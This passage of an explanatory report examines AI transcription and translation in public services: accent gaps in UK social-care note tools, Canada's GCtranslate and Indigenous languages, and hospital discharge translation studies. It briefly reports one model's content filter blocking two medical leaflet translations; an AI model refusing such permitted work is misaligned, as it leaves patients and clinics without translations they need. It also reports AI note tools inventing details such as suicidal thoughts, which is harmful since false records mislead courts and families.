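The sample was also tiny, with only two men per accent, so even a substantial gap could fail to reach significance. One of the southern speakers had error rates 13 to 20 points higher than the other, and the better-recognised Yorkshireman did about as well as the worse-recognised southerner. The same caution applies to the wrong words, since they come from the same four men and the statistical tests covered only the overall error rate. The York researcher cites stronger evidence from Nina Markl, who in 2022 compared 102 teenagers reading the same story. Amazon's system did best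 with speakers from Cambridge and significantly worse with those from Newcastle, Liverpool, Belfast and Bradford in West Yorkshire.

Many of the mistakes were easy to spot. A clerk who reads that someone was giving a man "an airport" will replay the tape and hear "an haircut". Wrong pronouns are harder to catch. One Yorkshire speaker's "Uh can get a bit inebriated" became "You can get a bit inebriated", which in a real interview could change the record of who had been drinking. One southern speaker's "them" became "him".

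The researcher concluded that Amazon's drafts could be good enough for clerks to correct, but Google's and Rev's were not. This judgement rests on a 2016 experiment in which people corrected transcripts with different error rates. Once the rate reached about 30%, typing from scratch was quicker, although people did not notice that the draft was slowing them down until about 45%. By that standard, correcting Rev's transcripts of Newcastle speech or Whisper's of the Scottish advice calls would take longer than typing from scratch, while correcting the fine-tuned model's, with an error rate of 24%, would save some time. The University of York's English Language Toolkit, which summarises the interview research, puts more weight on the errors and urges caution in high-stakes settings.

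The York researcher tested the systems in 2021 and 2022, and the software has improved since. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that police forces were still wary in 2025. Some had banned transcription tools from meetings between police, social workers and children because they doubted the tools' accuracy.

### Why councils went ahead

When a council social worker records a visit on a phone, the software usually transcribes the recording and then uses a language model to write a case note or assessment in the council's format. Magic Notes, made by Beam, is one of the best-known tools, and many councils use Microsoft's Copilot.

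For its report *Scribe and prejudice?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Oliver Bruff, one of the Institute's researchers, presented the findings in February 2026 at a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, which published a transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

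Most of the social workers said the tools saved time. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several described working normal hours for the first time in years. They could look at people instead of a laptop, and one used the time she gained to message children about their day at school. These are users' own reports, but they are consistent and describe a benefit to people in care as well as to staff.

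Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, in south-west Scotland, told the webinar how his council came to adopt Magic Notes. Staff in children's services were working an average of nine unpaid hours a week, and administration took up about a third of their time. The council could not recruit enough social workers and had no budget for more clerks. After seeing a demonstration, Morgan tried the tool in the adult protection team, which had many vacancies. Staff reported saving up to nine hours a week, and the council extended it to all of its social work. The council trained 1,100 people but did not require them to use the tool, and about 300 now do so regularly.

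Morgan told the webinar that the purpose was never to cut costs, but other councils have different aims. *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026) reports that figure for Lancashire County Council. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that an AI tool could help to replace the 22 social care jobs Worcestershire is cutting.

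Central government has encouraged adoption. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as saying that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork". The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service built their own tool, Justice Transcribe, for probation officers. *Productivity improvement*, a 2026 case study by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, uses it as an example of how to raise productivity. The auditors estimate that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* in Scottish Legal News. That is equivalent to roughly 280 full-time staff, at about 1,600 working hours each.

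A council that held back a tool because of its residents' accents would give up these large savings. It would also leave those residents with hurried notes that an overworked social worker writes from memory, and those notes contain errors too. The case for going ahead is therefore strong, provided someone catches the software's mistakes.

### Who checks the note

At every council in the Institute's research, social workers are responsible for checking the notes that AI writes. Developers and councils all call this having a "human in the loop", but they disagree on what it involves. Some social workers told the Institute that they glanced through a note for two minutes before pasting it into the council's system. Others checked each note line by line and saved no time. Nobody admitted to letting errors through, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records.

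Some of the errors were serious. One draft said a person had suicidal thoughts, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation, and the social worker deleted the passage. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or mentioned the weather and someone's pets when the social worker wanted the note to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child.

Bruff attributes these errors to the language models behind the tools and does not link any of them to a speaker's accent. But, as with medical notes, the note-writing step could make accent errors harder to find. The York researcher was confident that clerks would catch many mistakes because the raw transcript made no sense, as when "cut and chop with staff" became "cutting chocolate stuff". A language model writing a tidy note from this line will probably drop it or turn it into something plausible, so the social worker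 who reads the note won't see an odd phrase that needs checking.

Social workers have one advantage over police clerks, which is that they were present at the conversation. This helps only if they check the record soon afterwards and have enough time to do it. Bruff reported that some managers set a minimum number of people for staff to see each week once they had the tool. One council bought it to clear a backlog, and its social workers dealt with more cases but worked as many hours as before.

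Dumfries and Galloway has more safeguards than most of the practices Bruff described. Staff must edit every note and copy it into the case system themselves, and Morgan said he would stop using Magic Notes if it ever filed notes automatically. Line managers check that records are accurate and individual. The council also gave Beam 10 to 20 of its best case notes, with names removed, as a model for the software's style. However, Beam deletes its transcripts within 90 days, so an adult who later asks to see a childhood file, as many people who grew up in care do, will probably have no transcript to compare with the note.

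Human checking also matters to the public. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports a study in which 1,127 carers in England each saw one of three versions of a care assessment. The social worker took notes by hand in one version and checked notes written by an AI tool in another. The third version used AI notes without mentioning a check, and carers rated it much lower on nearly every measure of fairness. They rated checked AI notes above handwritten ones for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the applicant as a person.

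Missed errors also matter outside the council, because family courts use social workers' records when they decide where a child should live. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that the tools are already "impacting the integrity of written documents" in these cases. Social workers could face professional or legal consequences for a false record, according to *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in the magazine of BASW, their professional association.

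Some councils have responded by banning the tools in statutory work, where the law requires an assessment or decision, while allowing them for other tasks. This protects everyone equally in the most serious cases, including people with strong accents. Individual social workers also leave the tools off for some people, such as those with paranoia, and could do the same for someone whose speech the tools garble, if they knew about the problem.

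### Whether anyone tests for accent

The Institute's research describes some thorough council evaluations, including a few that involved people who had been in care. Most councils measured efficiency, partly because they had bought the tools to save time and partly because they lacked the staff to measure anything else. Bruff cited academic research on accents, not council tests, and listed unequal performance among the unanswered questions. Morgan's account of the decision in Dumfries and Galloway covers workload, data protection, procurement and consent, but does not mention any comparison of accents. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the Institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

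The government published guidance on AI in social care on 20 November 2026, mainly for local authorities. Dozens of them had adopted AI transcription tools long before then. The Department of Health and Social Care's press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), presents the guidance as a way for more services to use such tools.

In February 2026, ICS.AI, which sells chatbots and voice systems to public bodies, announced that it had commissioned the University of Sheffield to study how public sector AI handles UK accents, in a project led by the dialect researcher Chris Montgomery. The announcement cited a survey in which 52% of people in the UK said they worry that AI may not understand accents or dialects, with higher figures in Wales (57%), Northern Ireland (67%) and Scotland (71%) (Mitchell, 2026, *Study probes how public sector AI handles UK accents*).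 The survey did not measure failed calls, but the Scottish results for Whisper suggest that the worry is reasonable.

The study's first product was a review of five decades of research on British accents, which contains no error rates for any software, including ICS.AI's. The University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects* reports, as the main finding, that misunderstanding arises mostly from how listeners interpret speech rather than how people speak. This may be true of human listeners, whom the review considers, but it fits poorly with the evidence from Newcastle, where pronunciation caused most of the dialect errors. The finding is also convenient for a company whose product interprets what callers mean. The partners plan to turn the review into a method for evaluating public-sector systems, which would be more useful to a council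 than the review.

The review also found that research on British accents is concentrated in a few places, with Newcastle among the best studied. This affects procurement, because a council elsewhere may find no published recordings of its residents' speech and would have to make its own, with volunteers or actors.

A council testing for accent gaps would need more speakers than the York study had, because error rates can vary widely even among similar speakers. The York researcher cites tests in which Amazon's error rate ranged from 11% to 33% among people of similar age, accent and education. If speakers with the same accent typically differ from their group's average by about 6 percentage points, a council would need about 23 speakers of each accent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between two accents at the usual 5% significance level (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6/5)² ≈ 23).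 Ten minutes of speech from each person would come to less than eight hours of audio. The council would then have to pay someone to transcribe it accurately and to check the finished notes as well as the transcripts, since the notes go into people's files.

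## Canada: a government translator for French, human translators for Indigenous languages

Unlike the British councils, which bought their transcription tools from companies, Canada's federal government built its own AI translator, GCtranslate, from decades of official text in English and French. It is now installing the tool across the public service. The Translation Bureau, which is behind the tool, still relies on human translators for Indigenous languages such as Inuktitut. The same managers and security rules cover both groups of languages, so this contrast is better evidence about the effect of language than a comparison between countries.

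Federal law gives English and French equal status in federal institutions. In practice, this mostly means translating into French, because public servants write most documents in English. The Translation Bureau, part of Public Services and Procurement Canada, had 1,172 employees in March 2026, 683 of them translators, according to its *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*.

### Public servants who stopped waiting

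Public servants could wait days or weeks for the Bureau to translate a text. In the recorded talk *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (Canada School of Public Service, 2026), Zepporah Toh, who runs AI and cloud services at the department, says that impatient employees pasted their texts into Google Translate and similar sites. They could not know where those sites stored the text, some of which may have been sensitive, and the tools were not adapted to the French that Canadian officials use.

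In *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, Reevely and Hemmadi (2025) describe an internal Bureau presentation from December 2024 that they obtained under access-to-information law. According to the presentation, departments' demand for the Bureau's services fell by 17% in the 2023–24 fiscal year, although the government was apparently producing more text than before. The Bureau concluded that staff were getting translations elsewhere.

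Justice Canada had already launched its own translator, JUSTranslate, in October 2023. The department's staff may not paste privileged legal documents into a public website, and they were losing time copying translated text into presentations slide by slide. In the first year, they ran about 20,000 documents through the tool, totaling more than 57 million words, including tests. The department used it even for written submissions to courts and tribunals, but human translators still handled official legal publications.

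In 2016 the Bureau launched a machine translation tool, based on an older technology, to help public servants understand texts. By May 2025 it had a self-service tool whose users could ask for a human review. Many staff used outside sites anyway. If the government had held GCtranslate back until it was fully satisfied with the quality, they would probably have kept using tools that the Bureau had neither chosen nor tested.

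### Eight billion words of translated text

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and few institutions have as many of these pairs as the Canadian government. The Bureau trained GCtranslate on 8 billion words, according to the Government of Canada's press release *GCtranslate* (2025), which announced the tool. At their 2025–26 pace, the Bureau's professional translators would need about 32 years to produce that much text, or about 16 if the 8 billion words include both the originals and the translations.

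The Bureau's earlier work had prepared it for this, partly unintentionally. According to Toh's slides, it began translating weather alerts automatically around 1977. Around 2000 it introduced translation memories, databases that store each translated sentence for reuse, and in 2010 it pooled them. Translators got neural machine translation, the technology that preceded large language models, in 2017, and versions trained for the Bureau from 2020. Toh says that cleaning and organising the data still took a great deal of time.

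The corpus exists because, for decades, the law required the government to publish in both languages. The government paid people to write millions of matching sentences, which later became training data. Maltese seems to have benefited in the same way from its official status in the European Union. Burkert and colleagues suggested this explanation when Maltese did unexpectedly well in their translation test.

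Most federal translation runs from English to French, so much of the French in the corpus is probably translated. A model trained on it will pick up the government's terminology, but it may also pick up sentences that follow English too closely. Raymond Théberge was commissioner of official languages in 2024 and monitored compliance with the language law. That year he warned more broadly that AI tools often rely on English data, which can put French at a disadvantage, according to Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*. This concern applies more to general chatbots than to a tool trained on matching texts, and Théberge welcomed GCtranslate as a support for translation and language learning.

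### From one department to sixty-nine organisations

The department launched the tool for its own staff on 10 June 2025, under the name PSPC Translate. On 25 September it became GCtranslate and reached five more organisations: the finance and heritage departments, the federal police, the agency that tracks money laundering, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the public service, joined the trial later.

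Toh explains that senior executives wanted the smallest version staff could use, and wanted it quickly. The team did not have time for all the usual committees and documents. Toh presents this as a lesson for other projects, which should move "at the speed of AI and not the speed of government". Translators assessed the output before release, but the department skipped some of its normal checks under pressure to deliver, much as British councils under workload pressure did little testing for accents.

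The government-wide rollout began on 30 April 2026 and will continue until March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). That release, dated 18 June, said the tool had translated over 300 million words. By 30 June, the Bureau's count was about 380 million, and 69 organisations could use the tool.

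| | Professional translators | GCtranslate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | June 2025 to June 2026 |
| Words | about 253 million | about 380 million |
| English to French | about 93% | about 70% |
| French to English | about 7% | about 30% |

The percentages for professional translators leave out work for Parliament and work by translators stationed with a single client. The periods also differ by a few months. Even so, a tool that only seven organisations had for most of its first year translated one and a half times as many words as the government's professional translators did in a year.

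Not all of these words would otherwise have gone to the Bureau, since Toh says that staff use GCtranslate for everyday texts they would never have sent to a translator. The Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate*, a set of slides for new users, gives an average of 800 users and a million words a day in the first department. That is about 1,250 words per user, the length of a few emails or a short report.

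The French-to-English share is the most surprising figure in the table. It amounts to roughly 114 million words, compared with less than 15 million for professionals. The department also told Capital Current that it had seen a noticeable increase in translation in this direction since the launch. French speakers may be writing more in French because their colleagues can now read it, or English speakers may be translating French documents that they used to ignore or ask someone to summarise. Either change would make French more usable at work without requiring translations good enough to publish.

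### What staff may translate on their own

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, staff should use GCtranslate as their default AI translator for routine internal texts once it is available at their institution. Institutions must have a professional translator review translations of high-impact texts, such as those for the public or for ministers. The Secretariat strongly recommends, but does not require, a review of other translations so that both languages are of equal quality.

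According to the Bureau's slides, AI is appropriate for texts such as informal emails, meeting invitations, chat messages, personal notes and the minutes of internal meetings, but errors could have serious consequences in texts such as laws, Cabinet papers, strategic plans, contracts and anything for public release, including health and safety advisories.

Many documents, such as training manuals, safety procedures and instructions for claiming leave, fall between a meeting invitation and a news release. They are internal, and a department could reasonably call them routine, yet a mistake could injure someone or cost them money. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* offers a better test than who will read the text. It advises users to consider whether an error could mislead someone, endanger their health or safety, lead to a complaint or lawsuit,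 or violate their language rights. If so, a professional should review the translation or translate the text from scratch. But the person who wants the translation has to judge the risk, and often cannot read the result.

Individual organisations pass the rules on in their own words. In May 2026, Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) told staff that careful review was essential. It strongly recommended consulting the Bureau for highly visible content, or where errors could affect safety or public services, a weaker instruction than the Secretariat's "must" for public-facing texts. Staff can also ask a translator to revise a text through the tool, usually within one business day, so waiting time is no longer much of a reason to skip the review, at least for short texts.

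The Secretariat will know more about whether institutions have adopted the notice than about whether professionals are reviewing texts. Each institution has 90 days to confirm that it has implemented the notice or explain why it cannot. The notice does not require institutions to report how many high-impact texts they issued or how many of those a professional had checked. The Secretariat plans to reassess the arrangement within two years, and those numbers would be its most useful evidence.

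### Mistakes in a well-resourced language

MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026), published on a Canadian technology news site in November, reports a large number of errors in GCtranslate's first six months. The number alone does not show how good the tool is. GCtranslate had translated 142 million words by the time of Toh's talk in late 2025, and even at a very good rate of one error per 10,000 words, that would mean about 14,000 errors.

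The government's announcements report the number of words translated, and the Bureau's slides add a user satisfaction rate above 90%, but an error rate would be more informative. Satisfaction is a poor substitute because most of the translations are into French, and many of the people requesting them presumably write in English because they know it better. They can tell that the tool is fast and keeps their text private, but they can't easily tell whether the French is right. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, nevertheless credits GCtranslate with improving accuracy across departments.

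The Bureau's teaching examples illustrate such errors, although they come from its general warnings about bad translation, not from a test of GCtranslate. A sign, apparently at a security checkpoint, tells English readers to put their keys, coins and phones "in a bin", but the French version says *poubelle*, a rubbish bin. A road sign telling cyclists to ride in single file uses *un seul fichier*, which means one computer file or set of records.

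Both French phrases are spelled correctly, and the bin sentence would seem normal to a reader until they saw the rubbish bin. Translating the phrases back into English would not reveal either mistake, because *un seul fichier* comes back as "a single file" and a *poubelle* is a bin in British English. A French speaker at the checkpoint would notice the mistakes immediately.

French has nearly everything that low-resource languages lack, including abundant web text, a huge specialised corpus and hundreds of professional translators who can evaluate the tool's output. The Bureau still tells staff to review everything the tool produces. Machine translations in languages with less data need that review even more, but there are usually fewer people who can do it.

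### Fewer translators to check more text

The Bureau plans to shrink while the amount of machine-translated text grows. Its business plan for 2025 to 2030 would cut 339 employees by not replacing people who retire or resign. That is almost a quarter of the workforce, according to *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau*, a Canadian Press report published by ElliotLakeToday. The plan's stated reason is financial viability. In 2025–26 the Bureau's revolving fund, which is separate from its budget for Parliament, took in $141.6 million and spent $146.3 million.

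The staff count has already dropped, from the 1,300 Reevely and Hemmadi reported in May 2025 to 1,172 in March 2026. The two figures may not cover exactly the same people, but if they do, more than a third of the planned reduction happened in the first year.

The Canadian Association of Professional Employees represents about 800 of the government's translators, interpreters and terminologists, the specialists who standardise official vocabulary. Its main argument is that poor translation mostly affects French speakers, since over 90% of federal translation goes from English to French and English speakers read the original. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) quotes the union calling this "a two-tier system". Antoine Hersberger, the union's vice-president for translators, gave Capital Current the example of someone who misses out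 on a tax credit because AI translated the explanation badly and nobody checked it.

Under the Secretariat's notice, a professional must review an explanation of a tax credit on a public website, so Hersberger's example would now break the rules. In December 2026, the union told *Fédéral* (Vachon, 2026) that more and more translation in Parliament and the government passes through AI without review. Hersberger said that clients often expect hundreds of thousands of words in a few days because the tool exists, and that managers use the tool as an excuse to accept lower quality.

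The union has jobs to protect. *« Le français en paye le prix »* (Rebei, 2026) reports that it held a joint press conference with two other public service unions and opposition members of Parliament in October, on the eve of collective bargaining. Some of its claims also fit the record badly. Hersberger said in 2025 that clients who switch to AI usually return to human translators within months, after finding massive mistakes, but the Bureau forecasts in its business plan that demand will keep falling. Still, people with no translation jobs at stake agree with the union that AI translations need review. Kelly Burke, the current commissioner of official languages, says a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors. Elizabeth Marshman, who teaches translation at the University of Ottawa, told Capital Current that pages per day do not guarantee effective communication unless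 skilled people monitor the output.

The department replies that it is only following demand. Its spokesperson, Mario Morneau, told The Canadian Press that the reduction will include administrative and management jobs and that the final number could vary. He said the Bureau will keep enough staff for high-quality translation, use private firms when necessary, and adjust if demand rises.

Demand is an imperfect guide to whether departments still need human translators, because the government partly controls it. The 17% fall in 2023–24 came before GCtranslate, so the government did not create the trend. But it has since told every department to use the tool by default for routine work, and the Bureau charges for human translation. Departments under pressure to cut spending will order less human translation whether or not the tool's French is as good, so a fall in orders would reflect budgets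 as much as a judgement that translators are no longer needed.

Review also takes staff. If one word in ten of GCtranslate's output belonged to a text that a professional should check, that would have been 38 million words by June 2026, equal to 15% of what the Bureau's professionals translated in 2025–26. Checking is faster than translating, so the extra work would be smaller than this suggests, but the 69 organisations had only just begun to use the tool. Hersberger says requests to check AI output already add to translators' workloads, as does the Bureau's decision to send less work to freelancers.

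GCtranslate depends on these translators because the government intends to retrain it periodically on professionally curated text, which should stop it from learning its own mistakes. With fewer translators, the Bureau will have less new text of that quality, while new laws and programmes keep adding vocabulary missing from the old corpus.

### A language law that encourages AI and restrains it

Burke cites the equality of English and French as a reason for caution, and the Bureau warns that a bad translation can break the law. But having no French version can also break the law. Lombardo (2026), in *Des milliers de documents de travail seulement en anglais à Statistique Canada*, found thousands of internal documents available only in English on two platforms that Statistics Canada employees use. They included guides, training material, procedures and meeting minutes. One employee complained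 to the commissioner's office that this violated the right to work in French.

Professional translation of every set of minutes would be slow and expensive, which is presumably why nobody had ordered it. An AI tool could produce a French version of each in seconds. For minutes, which the Bureau considers suitable for AI, an imperfect French text is better than none, as long as readers know that a machine translated it. But for a procedure that tells people how to do their jobs, a wrong instruction could be worse than having to read the English.

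So the same legal duty gives a manager a reason to use AI widely and a reason to pay for review. The risk is that a manager uses AI widely but skips the review. The agency would then have a French version of everything, and an auditor who counted documents would find no problem. But French-speaking staff might still read the English versions because they do not trust the translations, which is the situation the law exists to prevent.

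### Indigenous languages

In 2025–26 the Bureau received over 1,150 requests for translation into Indigenous languages through its professional service, totalling about 1.2 million words. It also received five requests for interpretation, which took 668 hours. GCtranslate works only between English and French. It handles a million words a day, so the same volume in those two languages would take it little more than a day.

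The government has said it will add AI for these languages, but has not said when. Documents that Reevely and Hemmadi obtained list Indigenous languages among the longer-term plans for the tool. The September 2025 press release says that the Bureau "will explore the support that AI can provide" for them, and the June 2026 release repeats this word for word. In the nine months between the two releases, GCtranslate went from a trial to a government-wide tool.

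This selective deployment looks like a response to weak language coverage, but the government has not given that as its reason, and two other explanations are plausible. Indigenous-language work makes up less than half of one per cent of the Bureau's professional output, so automating it would save little money. Federal institutions also face little of the legal pressure that produced the French corpus and now encourages AI in French, because the Indigenous Languages Act of 2019 allows them to translate documents into Indigenous languages but does not require it.

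The data gap is large enough to explain the delay. At 1.2 million words a year, the Bureau would need more than 6,000 years to collect 8 billion words, and those words would be split among many languages.

Inuktitut, which Inuit speak across much of the Canadian Arctic, is better placed for machine translation than most Indigenous languages because it is a language of government. The legislature of Nunavut, the territory where most of its speakers live, publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English. In 2020 researchers, many of them from Canada's National Research Council, released about 1.3 million matched sentence pairs from debates between 1999 and 2017, which they believed to be the largest such collection for any Indigenous language of the Americas. Even if sentences averaged 20 words in each language, the collection would be less than a hundredth the size of the Bureau's corpus. It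 also consists entirely of parliamentary speech, so a model trained on it alone would be much better at translating discussions of budgets than a doctor's instructions.

Commercial tools can already translate Inuit languages. Microsoft added Inuktitut to its translator in 2021, working with the Government of Nunavut. In 2024 Google added Inuktut, the collective name for the Inuit languages of Canada, with help from Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national organisation that represents Inuit. Public servants could therefore paste text into one of these sites today, as they did with French, whatever the Bureau decides.

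Inuktitut is hard for machine translation systems because one word can express what takes a sentence in English. For example, *tusaatsiarunnanngittualuujunga* means "I can't hear very well". Most of these long words will appear rarely or never in the training text, so the model has to assemble them from parts, and one wrong part can change who is speaking or whether the statement is negative. Inuktitut also has several dialects and two writing systems, syllabics and the Roman alphabet. If a system scored well on legislative debates in one dialect, a clinic in another region still wouldn't know whether to trust a translated leaflet. An office would need a local reader to check the text, and that person could often have translated it themselves.

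The Bureau also cannot assume that it may use all the text it holds. First Nations, the largest group of Indigenous peoples in Canada, have set out principles known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), under which communities decide how others collect and use information about them. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami's 2018 national research strategy likewise calls for Inuit access to, ownership of and control over their data. Neither deals specifically with translation software. But if the Bureau applied the same principles to language, it could not decide alone to train a model on its old translations, as it did for French. It would first have to agree with the communities on who owns the model, who may use it and who can withdraw the text.

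## Translation in hospitals

A Canadian public servant can usually get a translator to check a short AI translation within one business day, but a patient leaving an emergency department at midnight can't wait that long. Staff give these patients discharge instructions, which explain the diagnosis, the medicines, any follow-up appointment and the symptoms that mean they should return. Most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, but many can't get a page translated on the spot, so staff often paste the instructions into Google Translate.

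### Google Translate in a Los Angeles emergency department

From March 2019 to February 2020, Taira, Kreger and colleagues tested how patients would understand instructions translated by Google Translate (*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, 2021). They chose 20 sentences that clinicians at a Los Angeles hospital often write for patients and used Google Translate to translate them into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, then explained in English what the translations meant.

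| Language | Volunteers | Meaning kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% | 87.4–97.7 |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% | 79.5–96.2 |
| Korean | 2 | 82.5% | 67.2–92.7 |
| Chinese | 3 | 81.7% | 69.6–90.5 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 77.5% | 61.6–89.2 |
| Farsi | 2 | 67.5% | 50.9–81.4 |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% | 38.4–70.7 |

A machine translation into Armenian changed an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain into one to take an anti-tank missile. This error is fairly safe because it is so absurd that the patient will ask someone about it. A Chinese translation was more dangerous. The English instructed patients to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, because their level was too high, but the translation instructed them to stop taking soybean. A patient might stop eating soy and keep taking the drug.

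The 40 Armenian judgements came from only two volunteers, who assessed the same 20 sentences, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval. The volunteers had also lived in the United States for 23 years on average, so recent arrivals would probably understand less. Taira and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not rely on Google Translate for patient instructions, even in Spanish.

### Haitian Creole and Somali

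Large language models soon gave staff another option. Ryan Brewster, a doctor in Boston, and colleagues compared professional translations of 20 standard discharge instructions for children with versions by Google Translate and ChatGPT-4. According to HealthDay (2024), the software did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that raters found potentially clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole in 33.3% of cases for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professionals.

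*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025) also covers Somali. Professional translators scored AI and human translations without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of translations with at least one error that could affect a patient's care, first for 148 sections of text in each language and then for the 34 complete sets of instructions they came from.

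| Language | AI, sections | Professional, sections | AI, complete sets | Professional, complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Professional translators made such errors too, and in Chinese more than half of their complete sets contained one. The raters may have been strict, which would inflate every figure in a row but would not explain why AI did so much worse than people in three of the four languages.

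Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found better results for Chinese. In their study of emergency discharge instructions, ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese, though fewer into Russian, and the potential for harm was 6% or less. The studies disagree partly because of what the researchers counted. If software translates 95% of sentences correctly and a set of instructions has 20 sentences, about 64% of sets will contain at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰). Raters may also have drawn the line between harmless and serious errors in different places. A vendor who quotes 95% accuracy should have to say whether that is the share of sentences or of patients' instructions translated without error.

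Doctors can prevent some translation errors by writing out every abbreviation, an easy precaution whatever software a hospital uses. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese versions of four sets of instructions. They judged some translations potentially harmful because the software had mistranslated an acronym or left it unexplained. Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate produced potentially harmful translations, and ChatGPT-4 did not. But only one translator per language rated the four texts from each tool, and the tools date from September 2024.

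### Four newer models and 22 leaflets

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero et al., March 2026) reported much better results. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 each translated 22 patient leaflets, half on vaccines and half on cancer, into Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese, Korean, Arabic, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. Two of the 704 translations failed because Kimi's content filter blocked them. The filter probably reacted to words for body parts or diseases, which would be a problem for clinics that hand out leaflets on sexually transmitted infections.

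The main test was round-trip translation, scored by software rather than people. The scoring program, LaBSE, turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It rates the similarity of the original English and the returned English from 0 to 1. The researchers treat scores above 0.90 as high and a difference of 0.05 as meaningful. They also had a different model do the return translation, compared the four models' translations with one another, and used another program, COMET, to compare each with a professional translation.

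| Comparison | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original and returned English, same model | 0.948 | 0.952 |
| Original and returned English, different model | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| Agreement among the four models | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| Similarity to professional translation (COMET) | 0.879 | 0.837 |

Only Tagalog and Haitian Creole count as low-resource here. The gaps in the first two rows are tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.066 and 0.084). The researchers describe fidelity in low-resource languages as equivalent, but acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove equivalence. To prove it, they would have had to decide in advance how large a loss of quality was acceptable and show that the real loss was smaller.

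In the fourth row, the high-resource languages score clearly higher. The models may word things differently from human translators in Tagalog and Haitian Creole, and COMET may work less well in languages with little text. But this is the only comparison that uses a human translation as its standard, so it deserves at least as much weight as the round-trip comparisons.

The leaflets may have been in the models' training data, because the texts and their professional translations are on public websites. To test this, the researchers shuffled the sentences in each leaflet. They found no significant change in score for 83% of the combinations of model and language, though Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%. Shuffling is a weak test, because a model that had memorised a leaflet sentence by sentence would still do well.

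AI translation into Haitian Creole has probably improved since 2024, since benchmarks show its gap with better-covered languages narrowing. How much it has improved for patients is unknown, because the 2024 evaluation had people judge the clinical harm of errors in discharge instructions, while the 2026 evaluation used software to score how closely translated leaflets matched reference translations.

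### What the automatic scores miss

Professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, while Claude's translations scored 0.987. This is probably because the score favors translations that stay close to the English, although Claude may have translated better than the professionals. A translator who rewrites an awkward sentence so that a parent can follow it will lose points.

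Like word error rate, the scores barely change when a translation omits one vital word, such as the "not" in an instruction not to take aspirin before surgery. Anyaegbuna and colleagues list reversed instructions and invented doses among the errors their method can miss, and they recommend that bilingual clinicians check a random sample of translations. A bilingual clinician would notice the missing "not" and know that a tenfold error in a dose matters more than a wrong clinic phone number. A 2026 study at CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, examines how automatic scores can differ from human reviewers' judgments of discharge instructions, even in Spanish, the language with the best results.

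The type of text affected the scores more than the language did. Cancer leaflets averaged 0.984 and vaccine leaflets 0.919, a gap about 16 times as large as the one between high- and low-resource languages. Both kinds of leaflet are edited and written in complete sentences. A doctor's hurried note differs from them much more than they differ from each other, and speech differs even more.

### Speech at the bedside

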